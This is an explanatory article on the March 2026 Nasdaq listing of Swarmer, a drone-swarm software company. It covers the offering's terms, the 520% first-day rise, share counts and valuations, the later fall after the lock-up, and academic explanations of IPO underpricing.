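# Swarmer's Nasdaq debut: the company, its drone software and the 520% first-day rise

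## What Swarmer is and how its share offering worked

Swarmer, Inc. is an American company with Ukrainian roots that makes software for coordinating groups of military drones. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol SWMR on 17 March 2026. Investors in the offering had paid $5 a share, and the stock closed that day at $31, a rise of 520%. According to Bloomberg's *AI Drone Software Stock Jumps 520% in Best IPO Since Newsmax* (2026), no US stock had made a better debut since the broadcaster Newsmax listed nearly a year earlier.

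Swarmer's share offering was small, raising $17.25 million before costs, slightly less than the company had already raised from private investors.

### The company before the listing

Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded Swarmer in May 2023, fifteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and incorporated it in Delaware. Swarmer writes software that lets one operator direct several drones, but it does not build drones itself. Its main customers are drone manufacturers, who license the software and install it on their own aircraft. Erik Prince, who founded the private military company Blackwater, was non-executive chairman when the shares listed.

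Swarmer's Austin headquarters is a sales office. Its engineers work in Kyiv and Warsaw, and it holds its intellectual property in Estonia. Swarmer has also changed how it presents itself. In September 2025 it announced a funding round from Kyiv as "Ukraine's Leading Drone Autonomy and Swarming Company". Less than five months later it announced from Austin that it planned to go public, and described itself as a drone autonomy company "supporting operations in Ukraine".

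Swarmer's early funding came in small amounts. D3, a venture fund that invests in defence start-ups, backed the company in 2023. A seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to professional investors, followed, but published accounts disagree on its size and date. AIN (2024), a Ukrainian technology news site, reported in September 2024 that Swarmer had just closed a seed round of $2.7 million, led by the US defence technology company R-G.AI, with Radius Capital, Green Flag Ventures and D3 taking part. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) put the round at $2.9 million and dated it to 2023. AIN's date is safer because it was reporting at the time, from information the company had given it. The larger sum may include D3's earlier investment, but neither outlet gives a breakdown.

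In September 2025 Swarmer raised a much larger round, a $15 million Series A (the usual name for the first large round after the seed). Broadband Capital Investments led it, and the four seed investors joined again, along with Network VC. Swarmer called this the largest single investment in a Ukrainian defence technology company since the start of the war, a claim consistent with what is known of the sector. Kyiv Post's *Swarmer's Drone AI Developer Price per Share Zooms to 8x Increase* cites data from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, showing that more than 50 Ukrainian defence start-ups raised a little over $105 million in total in 2025, about a seventh of which went to Swarmer. Euromaidan Press puts Swarmer's total private funding up to then at $17.9 million.

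### From filing to first trade

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The shares then trade on an exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them without having to negotiate with the company or an existing owner, as investors must before an IPO.

Swarmer sold only new shares in its offering, and neither the founders nor the earlier investors sold any of their own. The proceeds therefore went to the company. Later trading did not change the amount it raised, because a buyer who paid $31 on the first afternoon was paying another investor.

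Swarmer's shares began trading about six weeks after its first public filing. On 2 February 2026 the company published its registration statement, the disclosure document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the public. It had not yet set the number of shares or the price. On 19 February it proposed to sell 3 million shares at $4 to $6 each. The registration statement took effect on 16 March, and Swarmer set the price at $5, the middle of the range. Trading opened the next morning.

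When the SEC reviews a registration, it checks whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, not whether the shares are worth buying. The front of the prospectus carries the standard warning to that effect. Swarmer (2026) stated in the prospectus that it qualified as an "emerging growth company" and a "smaller reporting company", two legal categories that allow less disclosure than is required of a large company, and that it had chosen to use some of those allowances. Its shares were listed on the Nasdaq Capital Market, the tier of the exchange with the lowest entry requirements.

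### The underwriter and the extra shares

Companies usually sell IPO shares through an underwriter, an investment bank that finds buyers and, in most US offerings, takes on the risk that there are too few of them. Swarmer's underwriter was Lucid Capital Markets, a New York firm. It was the sole bookrunner, meaning it alone gathered investors' orders, advised on the price and decided how many shares each buyer would get. In bigger offerings, several banks usually share this work.

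The agreement was a "firm commitment": Lucid agreed to buy all 3 million shares from Swarmer and resell them at $5, and it bore the risk that some would go unsold. In return it kept 6% of the proceeds, or 30 cents a share, leaving Swarmer $4.70 a share before the other costs of the offering.

Lucid also had a 30-day over-allotment option to buy up to 450,000 more shares from the company on the same terms. Underwriters use these options to steady the price of a new stock. The bank typically starts by selling investors more shares than the company has agreed to issue, in this case up to 15% more, so it owes shares it does not yet have. If the price falls below the offer price, the bank buys the missing shares on the market, which supports the price. If the price rises, buying on the market would lose the bank money, so it buys the shares from the company instead.

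Lucid exercised in full its option to buy 450,000 shares from Swarmer for about $2.1 million. At the first day's closing price, those shares would have cost almost $14 million on the exchange. That brought the total to 3,450,000 shares sold for $17.25 million, according to Mintz, the law firm that represented Swarmer in the offering.

| Item | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original offering at $5 | 3,000,000 | $15.00 million |
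| Over-allotment option at $5 | 450,000 | $2.25 million |
| Total before costs | 3,450,000 | $17.25 million |
| Underwriter's 6% fee | | about –$1.0 million |
| Other offering expenses | | about –$1.5 million |
| Left for Swarmer | | about $14.7 million |

The net figure comes from Swarmer's (2026) announcement of the closing, when the buyers' money and the new shares change hands. The other expenses are what remains of the total costs after subtracting Lucid's fee. They would include lawyers, auditors and filing charges, as well as some of Lucid's own spending, which Swarmer had agreed to reimburse. Together, the fee and other expenses took up nearly 15% of the money raised. That share is high, as it tends to be in small offerings, because much of the legal and accounting work costs about the same whether a company raises $15 million or ten times as much.

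Swarmer said it would use the money to fund ongoing operations, including new capabilities and products, hiring, and integrating its software with manufacturers' drones, with the rest going to working capital and general corporate purposes. The closing announcement gave no amounts for these uses. Integration is necessary because Swarmer licenses its software to many different drone makers and has to get it running on each maker's hardware.

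### A Ukrainian first, with qualifications

Press coverage treated the listing as a milestone for Ukraine, but some of it went too far. When the company filed its papers, Kyiv Post wrongly wrote that Swarmer would become the first defence technology firm on Nasdaq. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade attack drone, had traded there for years. After the debut, Kyiv Post narrowed the claim to the first Nasdaq listing of a defence start-up that deploys its products in Ukraine.

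Swarmer was the first defence technology company from Ukraine to list on Nasdaq through an IPO, in which it sold new shares to the public. It was not the first Ukrainian business of any kind to reach the exchange. The telecoms operator Kyivstar listed in August 2025 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, a shell that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to combine with. Swarmer's origins and engineers are Ukrainian, but the company that listed is legally American.

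### How much of the company the public bought

The answer depends on which shares one counts, because of how the earlier investors held their stakes. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights, rather than ordinary shares, known in the United States as common stock. The most important of these rights is usually to be paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or shuts down. Investors in a public offering would not want to be paid after other shareholders, so preferred shares normally convert into common stock when a company lists.

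When the IPO closed, some of Swarmer's convertible securities became common shares, the same kind the public had bought, and others became pre-funded warrants. A pre-funded warrant is a right to receive a share for almost nothing, because the holder has already paid nearly all of its price. It is economically very close to owning the share, but until the holder exercises it, it carries no vote and is not counted among the company's existing shares. Large investors often ask for such warrants to keep their formal holdings low, since US rules require anyone with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, and place further restrictions on those above 10%.

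Two valuations published around the listing differ widely because they use different share counts. Bloomberg reported that the $5 price valued Swarmer at just over $60 million, which implies a little more than 12 million shares. A month earlier, the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, in *Autonomous drone operating software firm Swarmer sets terms for $15 million IPO* (2026), had valued the company at $117 million at the same price per share, which implies 23.4 million shares. Renaissance Capital used the fully diluted share count, which includes existing shares and all those that warrants, options and staff awards could create. The two counts differ by about 11 million shares, nearly as many as existed.

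On the narrower count, the public bought about a quarter of Swarmer in the original offering, and roughly 27% once Lucid had taken up the extra shares. On the fully diluted count, the final figure is a little over 14%. These percentages are approximate because they rest on rounded valuations, and the larger valuation predates the final prospectus. Someone who owned 1% of the existing shares after the IPO would own only about 0.5% if every holder of a warrant, option or award turned it into stock.

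Far fewer shares than either total were available to trade. The float is the portion of a company's stock that outside investors can buy and sell, and after an IPO it is usually kept small by a lock-up, an agreement by founders, directors and earlier investors not to sell for a set period, often 180days. This prevents them from flooding the market while the share price is still settling. If the lock-up covers everyone who owned shares before the listing, the float consists only of the shares the company has just sold. For Swarmer that would be 3.45 million shares, for which the offering's investors paid $17.25 million, and anyone else who wanted the stock in its first days would have had to buy it from them.

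## What the trading record shows

### The first four sessions

Swarmer's shares opened on Tuesday 17 March at $12.50, two and a half times what investors in the offering had paid. Nasdaq sets a new stock's opening price in an auction. Buyers and sellers enter their orders beforehand, and the exchange picks the price at which the most shares can change hands. The shares had therefore gained 150% before ordinary trading began, and only investors in the offering could profit from that part of the rise. By the close, at $31, investors who had kept their shares from the offering were up 520%, while those who had bought at the opening price were up 148%.

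The stock first fell more than 10%, triggering a trading halt less than a minute after it opened. Bloomberg reported several halts that day.

US exchanges automatically pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. They average the stock's trade prices over the previous five minutes and set a band around that average, normally 10% either way for a small company's stock priced above $3. No trade may happen outside the band. If sellers are still offering shares at the bottom edge or buyers are still bidding at the top edge after 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes and restarts with another auction. The pause gives people time to withdraw mistaken orders and new buyers or sellers time to arrive.

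A stock that has just opened has no five-minute average, so its band is based on the opening price instead. The lower edge of Swarmer's band was $11.25. PortfoliosLab, an investment research website, lists $11.25 as the stock's lowest price in its first months, so the fall probably stopped at that edge.

Trading halts slow a rising price but don't cap it, because the price band moves with the trades. Swarmer's shares went on to reach about $40, 700% above the offer price, before falling back to $31. Anyone who bought at the peak had lost more than a fifth of their money by the end of the afternoon.

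On Wednesday the price reached $65.04, more than double the previous close. During the session, *Swarmer Extends Explosive Rally A Day After Going Public*, from the investor social network Stocktwits, reported that the shares had fallen back to about $54. They closed at $55, up 77% on the day and 1,000% in two days. Bloomberg Law's *Tiny AI Drone Technology Company Surges 1,000% in Two Days* (2026) compared this with Newsmax, which had gained 2,230% over its first two days.

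The rally ended there. On Friday 20 March the stock fell 30% to $36.71, which puts Thursday's close at between $52 and $53.

| Session | Close | Change on the day | Gain on the $5 offer price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | $31.00 | +520% (from the offer price) | 520% |
| 18 March | $55.00 | +77% | 1,000% |
| 19 March | about $52.50 | about –5% | about 950% |
| 20 March | $36.71 | –30% | 634% |

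Investors who bought at Wednesday's close had lost a third of their money by Friday evening, while those who bought in the offering still had more than seven times what they had invested.

### Ten million shares traded, three million sold

More than 10 million Swarmer shares traded on the first day. The company had sold 3 million in the offering, or 3.45 million including the underwriter's extra shares, so each one changed owners about three times on average.

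Behaviour varied widely around that average. Some investors in the offering may have kept all their shares, while other shares passed through many accounts. Volume counts every sale, so a share sold three times in a day adds three to that day's total. Much of this repeated trading usually comes from day traders and from market makers, firms that quote prices to buy and sell all day and earn the difference.

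Sellers also did not need to have the shares in their accounts yet. US stock trades settle one business day later, and Swarmer's prospectus set Wednesday, 18 March, as the expected delivery date for the offering's shares. Tuesday's trades were due to settle on the same day, so the shares could be traded throughout Tuesday before they were delivered.

High turnover is a sign of intense short-term trading, but it doesn't measure how much more people wanted to buy than to sell, since every purchase is also a sale. It does affect how to read the closing price, which traders set by dealing in about 3 million shares among themselves. The usual valuation applies that price to the whole company, including nearly 9 million shares and pre-funded warrants that were not part of the offering, so a single purchase of 100 shares at $31 was enough to value all the others at the same price.

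Trading had slowed by 14 May, when the stock closed at $29.53. MarketBeat (2026), a financial data site, recorded volume of 450,830 shares that day, less than a twentieth of the first day's.

### What the company was worth on paper

Counting pre-funded warrants, Swarmer had 12,348,579 shares. Its market capitalisation (share price multiplied by number of shares) was $61.7 million at the $5 offer price, in line with Bloomberg's "just over $60 million", and $382.8 million at $31. The company gained about $320 million in paper value in a day, while the offering brought it less than $15 million after costs.

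Some data providers leave pre-funded warrants out of the share count, which makes the company look cheaper than it was. MarketBeat's valuation for 14 May, about $325 million at $29.53 a share, works out to only 11 million shares. The missing 1.3 million or so are probably those warrants.

Swarmer was worth about $725 million at the first day's close, based on Renaissance Capital's fully diluted count of 23.4 million shares. The fully diluted count had risen to about 28.5 million by June 2026, when the company filed a new prospectus.

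| Share count | Value at $5 | Value at $31 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 million: existing shares and pre-funded warrants | $62 million | $383 million |
| 23.4 million: fully diluted, February estimate | $117 million | $725 million |
| 28.5 million: fully diluted, June | $143 million | $884 million |

The $884 million figure is too high for 17 March, because it multiplies that day's price by a share count from three months later. Some of the share awards in that count did not yet exist on 17 March. Company filings list two awards to each founder, Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink, one of 1,341,840 shares and one of 400,000. The four awards total almost 3.5 million shares and are dated 18 March, the day after the first close.

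Shares set aside for staff reduce other shareholders' portion of the business only once the company has granted them and the staff have met the conditions, which usually means staying for several years. Sri (2026), in *Swarmer Stock Jumps Nearly 1,000% Since Debut*, warned on the evening of 18 March that Swarmer had set aside 5.4 million shares for stock-based pay, nearly half as many as existed at the time. Alaric Securities (2026), a broker, noted that the pool could grow by up to 5% a year.

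Warrants issued before the listing, by contrast, belong in a first-day share count. Insider filings from September show that one holder exercised warrants at $3.33 a share. These very likely date from before the listing, because a company about to sell stock to the public at $5 has little reason to issue new warrants at $3.33.

The same filings show why a fully diluted count, which treats every warrant as a free share, tends to overstate the effect on other shareholders. The holder gave up 899,988 warrants and received 819,487 shares. The gap fits a cashless exercise, in which the company keeps some of the shares as payment instead of cash. At a share price of about $37, the 80,501 shares withheld would have covered the $3 million cost.

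For the first day, $383 million is the sounder valuation based on the shares that existed, and $725 million is a reasonable upper estimate that includes existing claims to additional shares.

Both valuations are very high relative to Swarmer's 2025 revenue of $309,920. The $383 million valuation at the close was about 1,235 times that revenue, and the ratio on the wider share count was about 2,340. The ratio was already close to 200 at the offer price, so investors who bought at $5 were also paying almost entirely for future business.

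A ratio on such a small base is unstable, and one more contract worth $310,000 would have halved it. The ratio shows that the price was based on expectations, but not whether those expectations were reasonable. That depends on what customers had agreed to buy.

### Explanations offered at the time

Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, told Bloomberg Law on the second day that Swarmer was "hitting some of the most important buzzwords in the market", especially artificial intelligence. By Friday, the wars in Ukraine and Iran were also being cited as reasons for the rise. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Tech Maker’s 1,000% Surge Shows Latest Wall Street Fad* (2026) described new demand for stocks that combined geopolitics, defence technology and AI, and the word "fad" in its headline implied that this demand might soon pass.

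These remarks plausibly explain why people noticed the company, but they don't explain the price well. Russia's invasion was four years old, and investors had been excited about AI for years. Both facts were public when Swarmer priced its shares at $5 on Monday 16 March. The stock traded at $12.50 on Tuesday morning and $31 that afternoon, and causes that were present throughout can't by themselves account for a sixfold difference in less than a day. They were also still present on Friday, when the stock lost 30%.

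Strategists who speak to reporters also rarely know who is placing the orders, or why. Testing their explanations would require records of who bought, or a comparison with similar companies, such as drone makers that sold a much larger share of their stock to the public. If the war and AI were enough to explain the rise, those companies' shares should have jumped too.

Alaric Securities put more weight on supply. In a blog post on 21 March, it argued that a credible growth story had met a limited number of available shares, and that the price had temporarily stopped tracking the usual measures of value. It saw Friday's fall as the first hint of a return to normal. This explanation is easier to test than the one based on buzzwords, because it implies that the price should weaken as more shares become available. It doesn't establish how many shares would have kept the price near $5.

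The evidence about who bought the shares is only indirect. Stocktwits described its users, mostly individual investors, as expecting further gains after the first day, but people who post about a stock are not a random sample of its owners. By September, Equibles' *SWMR · Swarmer, Inc* (2026), a stock data page, listed 72 institutional holders with 8.6% of the shares, or roughly a million, which is fewer than a third of the number sold in the offering. Individuals and smaller firms may well have held much of the rest, but these figures date from months after the debut, and the buyers in March may have been different.

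### A second peak in June

The shares drifted down in the spring, with a lowest close of $27.14 in the fifty sessions to 18 June, and then more than doubled in about a month. In early June they rose 37.7% in a single day and reached a record $83.30, above the first week's high. PortfoliosLab valued the company at $1.26 billion around then, more than 4,000 times its 2025 revenue.

The shares fell on Friday 20 March but later reached their highest close, $78.52, more than twice that Friday's close.

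On 9 June the stock closed at $60.32. The brokerage Webull reported that Swarmer had filed to sell up to 3 million new shares over time to Lucid Capital Markets, the underwriter of its IPO, for as much as $181 million. That figure assumes a price of $60.32 per share, but MarketBeat recorded the shares at $41.79 by 18 June, down 31% in seven sessions or fewer.

Trading was calmer in the summer. On 13 August, the day Swarmer published its second-quarter results, its stock rose 8.4% to close at $42.99. On 10 September the company announced an agreement to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, largely with new shares. The stock gained 10% the next day and closed at $39.59.

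### The end of the lock-up and the September fall

The usual 180-day lock-up, counted from Swarmer's prospectus of 16 March, would have ended on Saturday 12 September, letting insiders and early investors sell from Monday 14 September. Over the twenty sessions from that Monday to 9 October, the share price fell 68%, from $39.59 to $12.66.

The timing is consistent with a shortage of shares having held the price up. Most of the company's stock had been off the market since the IPO, and its holders had good reason to sell, since those who had invested before the IPO had large unrealized gains.

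Directly reported sales were small, though. Directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a US-listed company must report their trades, normally within two business days. In a filing on 17 September, a Swarmer insider reported selling 23,885 shares at an average of $24.12, for about $576,000. Through 11 September the stock had never closed below $26.36, so the sale almost certainly took place in the week of 14 September. By then the price had fallen by almost 40%.

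Equibles counted two insiders who sold shares in the 90 days to 9 October, for a net $1.9 million, and none who bought. On 9 October, about 582,000 shares worth some $7.4 million were traded. The insider sales, spread over several weeks, cannot by themselves have caused the fall of more than $300 million in the company's value, although news of them may have deterred other buyers.

Transfers may have mattered more. The filings of 17 September also cover two blocks, of 1,124,981 and 223,599 shares, that their holders transferred at a price of zero. Such a transfer is often a fund distributing shares to its own investors, who then have no duty to report what they do with them. The larger block is exactly the same size as one that filings in March listed for Philip Wagenheim, a director. If both blocks went to investors who could sell freely, they would have added as many as 1.35 million shares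 to the supply, equal to 39% of the IPO. The filings don't show how many of those shares the new owners sold.

Other events at about the same time gave buyers reason to offer less. According to secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026), the Ratel deal would create about 1.06 million new shares at closing, and 4.42 million more if the business met its targets through 2028. Swarmer had also been selling new stock under its June agreement with Lucid. Some shareholders may also have disliked the acquisition. Daily prices are not enough to separate these effects from that of the lock-up ending.

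Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, were active too. The number of shares sold short rose from about 796,000 in the figures available on 11 September to about 1.13 million, then fell to 751,000 by early October. Equibles puts the 796,000 shares at 6.7% of the float, but it counts all 11.92 million existing shares, most of which had been locked up. The same 796,000 shares were 23% of the 3.45 million sold in the IPO. The true proportion lies between the two, because the company's share sales to Lucid had added to the tradable stock over the summer.

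By mid-October the price was about $10. Stock Analysis' *Swarmer, Inc (SWMR)* (2026) listed a previous close of $9.85 and a new low of $9.35. Everyone who had bought on the exchange before October and kept their shares was losing money, including the few who had paid the low of $11.25 in the first minute of trading. Investors who bought in the offering had still nearly doubled their money.

The company's market value had held up better than its share price because there were more shares. Stock Analysis put its market capitalisation at $157 million, using a count of 15.61 million shares. A few days earlier, Equibles had given almost the same value, using a price of $13.13 and the older count of 11.92 million. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from an insider's conversion of 3,997,762 rights into ordinary shares, recorded in a filing of 12 August. At $157 million,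 Swarmer was still worth two and a half times its value at the offer price, and more than 500 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

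## What research on first-day share price jumps can explain

New shares usually rise on their first day, though rarely by anything like 520%. Jay Ritter, an emeritus finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard records of American IPOs. His *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) covers 9,343 of them from 1980 to 2025 and reports an average first-day return of 19.0%. The median was only 7.0%, because a few very large gains pull the average up. Almost 30% of the stocks closed at or below the offer price. In 2025 the average across 90 offerings was 29.3%, well above the two previous years but far below the 71.2% of 1999, at the height of the internet boom.

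Swarmer's offer price was only just high enough for Ritter's sample, which leaves out offerings priced below $5. In 2025 that rule excluded 109 offerings, more than the 90 he counted.

### Money left on the table

Economists multiply the difference between the offer price and the first closing price by the number of shares sold, and call the result "money left on the table". For Swarmer that is $26 times 3.45 million shares, or about $90 million, compared with $17.25 million raised. Ritter excludes over-allotment shares, which would lower the figures to $78 million and $15 million. By either method, Swarmer left $5.20 on the table for each dollar it raised, because this ratio equals the first-day return. The average for US companies from 1980 to 2025 was 21 cents.

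The first-day gain went to the investors who received shares from Lucid, at the expense of Swarmer's existing owners. At $31 a share, Swarmer could have raised the same $17.25 million by selling about 556,000 shares instead of 3.45 million.

That comparison assumes that Lucid could have sold the whole offering at $31, but it might not have found enough buyers. Swarmer left about $26 million on the table if the shares are valued at their opening price of $12.50, and about $17 million at the mid-October price of $9.85. Even the lower figure is roughly what the company raised, so $5 looks low by any of these measures, but most of the $90 million depends on treating the first day's closing price as the right one.

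Larger companies have given up far more in dollars. When the design software company Figma listed in July 2025, its shares rose from $33 to $115.50 on the first day. The law firm Olshan cited an estimate that Figma and its selling shareholders could have collected $3 billion more.

### Compensation for uninformed buyers

The economist Kevin Rock offered an influential explanation in 1986. Some investors know more than others about what a new company is worth, and they order heavily when an offering is cheap and stay away when it is expensive. Other investors can't tell which is which, so they get only a fraction of the shares they order in cheap offerings and all of them in expensive ones. Economists call this a winner's curse, because getting a full order suggests that the shares are overpriced.

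Suppose that two companies each offer shares at $5, and that one is worth $7 a share and the other $4. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares of each. Informed buyers order heavily from the first company, so the investor gets only 25 of its shares and gains $50, but gets all 100 shares of the second and loses $100. The average first-day return on the two stocks is 10%, but this investor has lost $50 overall and will stop buying. To keep such investors in the market, both companies would have to cut the price to $4.60, so that the gain and the loss are $60 each. The average first-day return is then almost 20%.

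Studies of who received shares give mixed support to Rock's account. The abstract of a paper by Michaely and Shaw reports that, as Rock predicts, IPOs are not underpriced in markets where investors know they will not be competing with better-informed buyers. *The Winner's Curse and Lottery-Allocated IPOs in China* also found that the winner's curse could explain the underpricing in its sample, in which lotteries decided who got shares. But Hanley and Wilhelm (1995), using American allocation data, found that institutions failed to avoid overpriced offerings. This fits poorly with Rock's argument, which requires informed investors to leave the bad issues to others.

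Rock's account can explain a discount on Swarmer's shares but not one this large. Among American IPOs since 1983 that fell or ended flat on the first day, the average loss was only 3.7%, according to the turnover tables in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). A 520% gain on Swarmer would offset about 140 such losses on equal investments, far more compensation than anyone would need. Swarmer was harder to value than most companies because it had almost no revenue, but this seems to make little difference on average. From 2001 to 2025, shares in companies with sales under $10 million rose 20.4% on their first day, compared with 19.1% for all companies.

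### What the underwriter gains from a low price

An underwriter's fee rises only slightly with the offer price. Each extra dollar on Swarmer's offer price would have brought the company about $3.2 million after Lucid's 6% fee, and Lucid about $207,000. A lower price makes the shares easier to sell and reduces the risk that the bank has to keep some. Clients who receive cheap shares may also return the favour by trading through the bank or giving it other business.

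If Lucid had sold every share at $31, its fee would have been about $5.4 million higher, but its clients would have missed out on the $90 million gain. The bank therefore does better from the low price if more than 6% of its clients' gain comes back to it in some form. Nothing published suggests that this happened with Swarmer's shares, but the possibility is why a percentage fee is weak protection for the company.

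Owners often accept the result, perhaps because the same rise makes them richer on paper. Swarmer's founders and early investors kept about 9 million shares and pre-funded warrants, which gained more than $230 million on the first day.

Lucid was the only underwriter, so there was no second bank to argue for a higher price. Lucid's size may matter too. Michaely and Shaw found that offerings by reputable banks were less underpriced and did better in the long run. In Ritter's figures for 2012 to 2021, 140 IPOs led by banks in the lowest tier rose 38.2% on their first day, against 23.6% for all IPOs. But Swarmer was venture-backed, and the 36 venture-backed IPOs in the lowest-tier group rose only 7.1%. That sample is small, but it is a reason to be cautious about attributing Swarmer's jump to its choice of bank.

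The offer price is a better clue. Underwriters usually raise the price when investors order heavily, though by less than demand would allow. Since 1980, IPOs priced above their proposed range have gained 50% on average on the first day, compared with 12% for those priced within it. Ritter's figures cover only IPOs with a range midpoint of $8 or more, so they exclude Swarmer. Still, Lucid priced Swarmer's shares at the midpoint of the range it had proposed in February. Either the orders were unremarkable, or Lucid saw strong demand and chose not to raise the price.

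### When optimists set the price

Both of these accounts are about why the offer price was low. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the market price may instead be too high. Investors disagree about what a stock is worth, and those who think most highly of it buy. Those who think it overpriced can act only by selling short. If borrowing shares is hard or expensive, their opinions don't affect the price. D'Avolio, in a study of the share-lending market, says the marginal investor will then be an optimist.

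Ten investors might each be willing to buy one share but value it differently, at $2, $4, $6 and so on up to $20, for an average of $11. If only three shares are for sale, the three most optimistic investors buy them and the price can settle at $16. If eight are for sale, the price has to fall to $6 to bring in enough buyers. Short selling has the same effect as adding shares. If the three most pessimistic investors could each borrow and sell one share, six shares would need buyers instead of three, and the price would drop to $10.

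The model predicts greater overpricing when opinions differ more and short selling is harder, and it predicts prices to fall later as more shares come onto the market. *Short Sales Constraints and Aftermarket IPO Pricing* notes that new stocks do tend to perform poorly in later years, especially around the end of the lock-up. Internet companies in the late 1990s typically had about 80% of their shares under lock-up, and the supply of tradable shares grew sharply around when their prices collapsed.

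This description fits Swarmer better than the other two do. Its float was probably little more than a quarter of the company. Opinions about a business priced at 200 times its revenue were bound to differ widely, and the heavy trading is consistent with that. On the busiest of their first three days, IPOs since 2001 that gained more than 60% had trading volume equal to 118.6% of the shares issued, according to Ritter's turnover tables. Swarmer's volume was more than 330% of the shares issued on its first day. The stock also fell sharply after the lock-up probably ended.

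The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that pessimists can't easily sell short. Edwards and Hanley (2010) found that short selling was common in newly listed stocks and higher where underpricing was greater, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They concluded that other factors may be responsible for underpricing. Their result is about IPOs in general, and borrowing shares to short may be much harder when only 3.45 million trade. However, investors had shorted hundreds of thousands of Swarmer shares by September, though the price chart doesn't show whether they could have done so in March.

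Lucid's order book would settle part of the argument by showing how many shares investors had requested at each price before 16 March. Orders for many times the number available would mean that Lucid knowingly priced the shares far below demand. If orders had barely matched the number available, most of the demand would have appeared only once trading began. The allocation list would show whether informed investors crowded out the rest, as Rock's account requires, and whether the recipients were clients who brought Lucid other business. Testing Miller's account would require the number of shares available to borrow on 17 and 18 March and the fee for borrowing them. Share-lending firms collect such figures, but the order book and the allocation list normally stay private.

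### Low-priced offerings as a group

Low-priced offerings tend to be small, come from young companies and attract individual investors. They also tend to rise more on the first day. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), a companion set of tables on long-run returns, includes 250 IPOs from 2001 to 2023 with a price range centred below $8. These rose 70.3% on average on the first day, compared with 17.7% for the other 2,517. A low share price has no economic meaning of its own, since a company can divide itself into as many shares as it likes.

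Some of these shares cost less than $5, and those rose most, by 113% on average. The average for the other 145 offerings works out at about 39%, which is the fairest benchmark for Swarmer. That is twice the long-run average for all IPOs, but it still leaves most of Swarmer's 520% gain unexplained.

Among the 250 offerings, profitable companies rose 110.4% and loss-making ones 45.3%. Scarcity of shares may be one reason for the difference, because Nasdaq let profitable companies list with much less stock in public hands.

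### What happened to earlier stocks that jumped

Most stocks that double on their first day do badly afterwards. Ritter made this point in a study of 21 recent cases, including Netscape and Yahoo, which the University of Florida reported in *IPOs That Double At Debut Usually Dive In The Long Run* (1997). Gulf Times reported in June 2025 that, by his figures, nearly 90% of the 316 stocks that had doubled on their first day since 1980 lost money over the next three years. About 59% of all IPOs from 1975 to 2020 lost money over the same length of time. The following returns are all measured from the first day's closing price, so they apply to someone who bought after the jump.

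| Stocks | Period after the first close | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 21 IPOs that doubled, 1993–1996 | to 17 March 1997 | –34% |
| 316 IPOs that doubled, 1980–2023 | three years | –46% |
| 250 low-priced IPOs, 2001–2023 | three years | –60% |
| Ten biggest first-day gainers of 2024 | to the end of 2024 | +29% |
| Ten biggest first-day gainers, January–September 2025 | to the end of September 2025 | –6% |
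| All 9,181 IPOs, 1980–2023 | three years | +19% |

Much of the 46% loss reflects the collapse of internet stocks. About 190 of the 316 companies went public in 1999 and 2000, just before or during the collapse, and almost any stock bought then did badly. The low-priced group starts in 2001 and so excludes those years, but it did even worse, trailing the market by about 91 percentage points.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Lazzaro and Damyanova (2025) of S&P Global. They show that a large first-day rise is not always followed by a quick fall, but they cover only ten stocks from each year and track them for less than 12 months. The 2024 group also rose less on the first day, by 91% on average.

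Low revenue and a high valuation are warning signs on their own. In an interview for Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), Ritter said sales best distinguish later winners from losers. Companies with less than $100 million in sales trailed the market by 34.3% over three years, and those priced at more than 40 times sales trailed it by 15.4%. Swarmer was priced at about 200 times sales before its shares rose.

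These findings don't determine how any one company will do. Shares in the restaurant chain Chipotle doubled on their first day in 2006, and the company became one of the market's great successes. But Swarmer's shares fell 68% in seven months, from $31 to about $10, already a larger loss than the three-year average for low-priced offerings.

### Newsmax and other small offerings

Newsmax, the benchmark in Bloomberg's headline about Swarmer, raised $75 million in March 2025 by selling shares at $10 in a "best efforts" offering, in which the bank sells what it can without promising to buy the rest. The stock closed its first day at $83.51, and its two-day gain of 2,230% implies a price of about $233. By mid-June, according to InvestmentNews' *IPO shares' first-day doubling at fastest pace since 2021*, it was 24.2% above the offer price. Someone who bought at the second day's close had lost about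 95% in eleven weeks. The equivalent loss on Swarmer, from $55 to $9.85, was 82% over seven months.

Several smaller offerings are closer comparisons. The prices below come mainly from Ritter's *Big IPO Runups of 1975-2025* (2025), and the amounts exclude over-allotment shares.

| Company | First day | Offer price | First close | Amount raised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsmax, broadcaster | March 2025 | $10 | $83.51 | $75 million | 735% |
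| AeroClean, air purifiers | November 2021 | $10 | $78.94 | $25 million | 689% |
| U Power, electric vehicles | April 2023 | $6 | $43.18 | $15 million | 620% |
| Swarmer, drone software | March 2026 | $5 | $31.00 | $15 million | 520% |
| zSpace, classroom technology | December 2024 | $5 | $22.00 | $9 million | 340% |
| AIRO, drones | June 2025 | $10 | $24.00 | $60 million | 140% |

Ritter lists eight offerings of less than $40 million between 2021 and 2023 that gained over 400% on their first day, and four of them rose more than Swarmer. The four were AeroClean, U Power, a vaccine developer and a Chinese financial firm. They had little in common except the size of their offerings, and none relied on a war to attract buyers. This suggests that the scarcity of shares mattered more than drones or AI. The list can't prove it, because it includes only stocks that jumped, and many equally small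 offerings did not.

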